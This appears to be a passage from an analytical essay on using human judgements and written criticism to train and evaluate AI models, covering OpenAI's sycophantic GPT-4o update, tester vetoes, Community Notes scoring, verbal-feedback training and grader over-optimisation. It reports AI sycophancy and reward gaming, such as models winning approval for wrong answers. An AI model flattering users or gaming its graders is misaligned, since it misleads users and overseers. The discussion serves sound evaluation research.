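Storing a judgement doesn't push outputs towards the judge's opinion, because no output is rewarded for matching it. The record can still be useful later: if somebody three years from now builds a checker for invalid steps in arguments, 500 old essays with ethicists' reasons attached will help show what it misses. The laboratory should keep some of these records out of all training, including the training of judge models, so that the checker can't have already learned the answers.

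Opinions can also guide spending on measurement. If 15 of 40 comments complain that essays misstate the opposing view, the laboratory has a reason to commission a measure of that fault. If the complaint is mistaken, the laboratory wastes a study but doesn't distort the model. Part of the budget should still go to examining randomly chosen essays, to look for faults the panel hasn't noticed.

It is less clear that opinions help in choosing individual outputs to study. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) mentions work that uses raters' uncertainty in *active learning*, where a program picks the next examples for people to label. But when Ye and Benton tried a similar idea, choosing the outputs on which a weak grader and the expert disagreed most, the expert's comments improved the grader no more than comments on randomly chosen outputs did. They had only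 about 100 outputs to choose from, so a larger pool might give a different result.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

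Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, tried the update on a small number of users, and had in-house experts talk to it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. The company had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease, and released the update.

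The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial measured whether people liked the new version, but OpenAI also needed to know whether the model served its users well. The experts had noticed a problem that no test covered.

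OpenAI now calls the release "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

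Willison (2025), a software developer, found the first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The case shows that experts can be right to feel uneasy about an update even when the measurements look good. It doesn't show how often they are right, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

### The power to block

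Letting testers' opinions block a release puts little optimization pressure on those opinions, because each release needs only one decision, while a training run may use 100,000 scores. The pressure grows if developers keep resubmitting a model. If testers have a 10% chance of missing a fault each time, and the developers change other things without fixing it, the fault has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts. The laboratory should therefore count the attempts and show the testers all earlier objections.

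The opposite danger is that, because nobody can check an unscored opinion, evaluators could block a model because they dislike the team that built it, or approve one because a deadline is close. Even honest testers can block too many models. Suppose each of ten testers has a veto and a 5% chance of objecting to a good model. If they judge independently, they will block 40% of good models. Requiring two objections reduces this to 9%, but it also makes real faults easier to miss. If each tester has a 30% chance of noticing a fault, the chance of blocking the faulty model falls from 97% to 85%.

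A reasonable compromise is to let a single objection delay a release while somebody investigates the objection. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could have tested how often the old and new versions agreed with users' false claims.

Several rules would make arbitrary decisions harder:

- Testers write down their judgements before they see any results. Otherwise, good numbers may talk them out of a doubt, and numbers they dislike may inspire one. Scientists register predictions before an experiment for a similar reason.
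- An objection identifies the outputs that prompted it and the written standard they break, so that other people can look and disagree.
- It also states what finding would remove it, and it lapses after the investigation unless somebody renews it with reasons.
- The laboratory keeps approvals as well as objections, and later compares both with what happened after release.

These rules would prevent some abuse, but they can't help if most of the panel shares the same bias. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add explanatory notes to posts, deals with this by publishing only notes that raters who usually disagree both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula it fits to the ratings:

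predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ × fₙ is the part that depends on how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose eight ethicists on the laboratory's panel favour organ markets (fᵤ = 1) and two oppose them (fᵤ = −1). The supporters rate one essay 0.9 and the opponents rate it 0.1, while both groups rate a second essay 0.6. The first essay has the higher average, 0.74 compared with 0.60. But if μ and iᵤ are zero, the first essay's ratings fit iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0.4, while the second's fit iₙ = 0.6 and fₙ = 0. The second essay therefore ranks higher on iₙ, despite the panel's imbalance.

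Both groups can still be wrong, so the score doesn't measure accuracy. People can use it to decide which AI-written work to publish without rewarding the writer. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test on X in which about 13% of an AI writer's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes. Only 1.1% of the AI notes reached unhelpful status, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. The AI notes had less time to collect ratings, which lowered their chance of reaching either status.

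### Criticism as text to learn from

A comment such as "paragraph 4 assumes that consent rules out exploitation" contains far more information than a mark of 6. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of this information they keep. The methods that keep the most train the model on the whole comment. Others use comments to select outputs for the model to imitate, or reduce them to a score for each step. The methods that keep the least reduce a comparison of two answers to a single number.

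Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, kept the whole comment. They put it in front of the prompt and trained the model to reproduce the answer that had received it. The model learned which kinds of answer attract which comments, so a user could then ask for a good answer by putting praise in front of the question. Ideally, the new probabilities follow Bayes' rule:

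P(answer | praise) ∝ P(answer) × P(praise | answer)

Suppose a model writes essay A 80% of the time and essay B 20% of the time, and a critic praises A 10% of the time and B 60% of the time. Then 8% of the model's outputs are A with praise and 12% are B with praise, so when the model is asked for an essay that earns praise, it writes B 60% of the time.

Although nobody assigned a score here, the formula implicitly maximises one. Luo and colleagues show that it gives the policy that maximises log P(praise | answer) minus a KL penalty. Apart from the penalty, this reward closely resembles the log p(Yes) that Rentschler and Roberts used. Training on that reward eventually taught their model to win approval for wrong answers.

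The penalty limits how far the policy moves in one round, but Luo and colleagues added a second stage. They had the model write answers in response to praise, collected new comments on those answers, and trained it again. In the example, each ideal round multiplies the odds of B by six, so its probability rises from 20% to 60%, 90% and then 98%. Repeated rounds therefore push the model much further toward the critic's opinion than a single round does.

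The test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writing the comments. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO reached 38.4% using scores from the same critic. The model had also learned to link the comments to correctness. On MATH-500, it got 68.5% right when asked for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% when asked for one that would earn harsh criticism.

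When the praise mentioned conciseness, the answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues removed comments about length. For the first stage, they also used known answers to select one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, which nobody could do for the kidney essays.

Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained on full comments may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong. The laboratory should therefore use specific criticisms that other readers have checked, and leave out general praise. It can label each comment with the critic's position, so the model can learn what supporters and opponents of organ markets would each object to without averaging their views. It should also limit the number of rounds and have other people read the results.

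### Criticism for the grader

Written criticism can instead improve the model that gives the scores. This still produces a stand-in score, but experts keep correcting it as training changes the outputs. Ye and Benton call this approach *online natural language feedback* and tested it in two experiments. In the one with research plans, Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the other, Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert while Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories. Both times, the grader started as a copy of the small model.

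In one version, they updated the grader by changing its instructions:

1. The expert comments on a sample of outputs, and a strong model turns the comments into a rubric for the grader.
2. The small model trains on the grader's scores for 50 steps.
3. The expert marks about 100 new outputs.
4. If the average mark has fallen by at least one standard deviation, training stops, the expert comments on new outputs, and the grader gets a new rubric. Otherwise, training continues.

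The third step matters because Ye and Benton found *over-optimisation*, where the grader's scores rise as the expert's fall, difficult to reverse.

In the other version, they fine-tuned the grader on the expert's full written assessments. This made the grader more robust, so they updated it every few hundred steps without waiting for signs of over-optimisation. The lightest schedule used 3,000 expert assessments at the start and 1,500 at each update.

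They measured success as the share of a gap:

share recovered = (final score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

All three scores come from the expert model. The small model reached the best score when it trained directly on about 100,000 expert marks, which raised the score for stories by 39 points out of 100 and for plans by 18.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
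| Small model without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with updated rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, lighter schedules | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, heaviest schedule | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

New rubrics did little after the first update, and for the research plans they did no better than the original grader. Fine-tuning worked much better, but only with the written feedback. When a grader learned only from the expert's scores, over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update.

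The expert may not need to give marks. In another variant, the grader assessed stories with access to the expert's comments, then learned to reach the same assessments without them. This worked as well as training on comments and marks together. Human experts may find it easier to give only comments, since an ethicist can explain what is wrong with an argument more easily than she can decide whether it deserves 61 or 64.

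Ye and Benton relied on the expert model to define success. They also chose by hand when to stop the direct training that set the best score, because the outputs eventually lost their variety, and they ran each method only once or twice.

The laboratory could try this for its research proposals, using the pilot studies to check the experts. At £50 per assessment, the lightest schedule with two updates would cost £300,000. The method is less suitable for the kidney essays, because the laboratory would have to choose whose judgement the grader should learn.

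### Predicting what raters will say

A model can also learn to predict how particular people will respond to an essay. The laboratory can score these predictions because it can observe the responses. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that rater 14 will say an essay contains an invalid step. If she says yes, the Brier score of the prediction is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The score is the same even if she is wrong about the essay, because the model was predicting her answer.

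For ratings on an ordered scale, the *ranked probability score* is a better choice because it also counts how far off a prediction was. If a rater calls an essay "good", a confident prediction of "fair" gets a penalty of 1 and a confident prediction of "poor" gets 2. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) tested a method for adjusting a judge model to predict human ratings, using this score and a version of the Brier score that also counts errors. The average error across 14 benchmarks fell from 0.989 for the unadjusted judge to 0.466, though a standard statistical correction had already reduced it to 0.495.

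Predicting the judgements of individuals or groups preserves disagreements that an average would hide. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes Jury Learning, a method that predicts each rater's vote from the text and information about the rater. A developer can then choose who sits on a simulated jury. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares such methods by the average difference between predicted and actual ratings. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), information about raters' identities and backgrounds improved predictions mainly for texts on which people disagreed.

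The laboratory could reward a model for accurate predictions much as it rewards correct maths answers. The model that makes the predictions should not also write the essays, because it could improve its score by writing essays whose ratings are easy to predict.

### When a prediction becomes a reward

Once a laboratory rewards essays for their predicted ratings, the prediction becomes a stand-in score, and training can favour essays that are rated too high by mistake. Suppose a panel would give each of 1,000 essays an average mark of 6, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest prediction will be about 7.6, although the panel likes that essay no more than the others. New ratings can correct such prediction errors, but not the panel's own mistakes.

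Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, first trained a judge model to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. A 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 58.1% to 77.3% accuracy, and reached 80.9% on papers published after the training period. These figures are meaningful because anyone can check the judge's predictions against citation counts.

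They then used this judge to train another model to propose research ideas. The judge compared each idea with the others in its group, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73.0% when the reward came from a judge with no citation training, so most of the improvement over an even split didn't depend on learning to predict citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas in experiments. It is therefore unknown whether the ideas would attract more citations or lead to better research.

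Li and colleagues propose a similar reward for AI systems that write Community Notes. A model would predict how different types of user would rate a note, and the reward would be the helpfulness score calculated from those predictions. They warn that simply maximising this reward would produce bland notes, and that AI systems may learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes that raters find helpful. Their main safeguard is that people, not the predictor, decide which notes to publish.

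The laboratory could predict which kidney essays supporters and opponents of organ markets would probably disagree on, and ask the panel to read those first. It shouldn't reward essays for high predicted marks, because that would train the model to please the panel.
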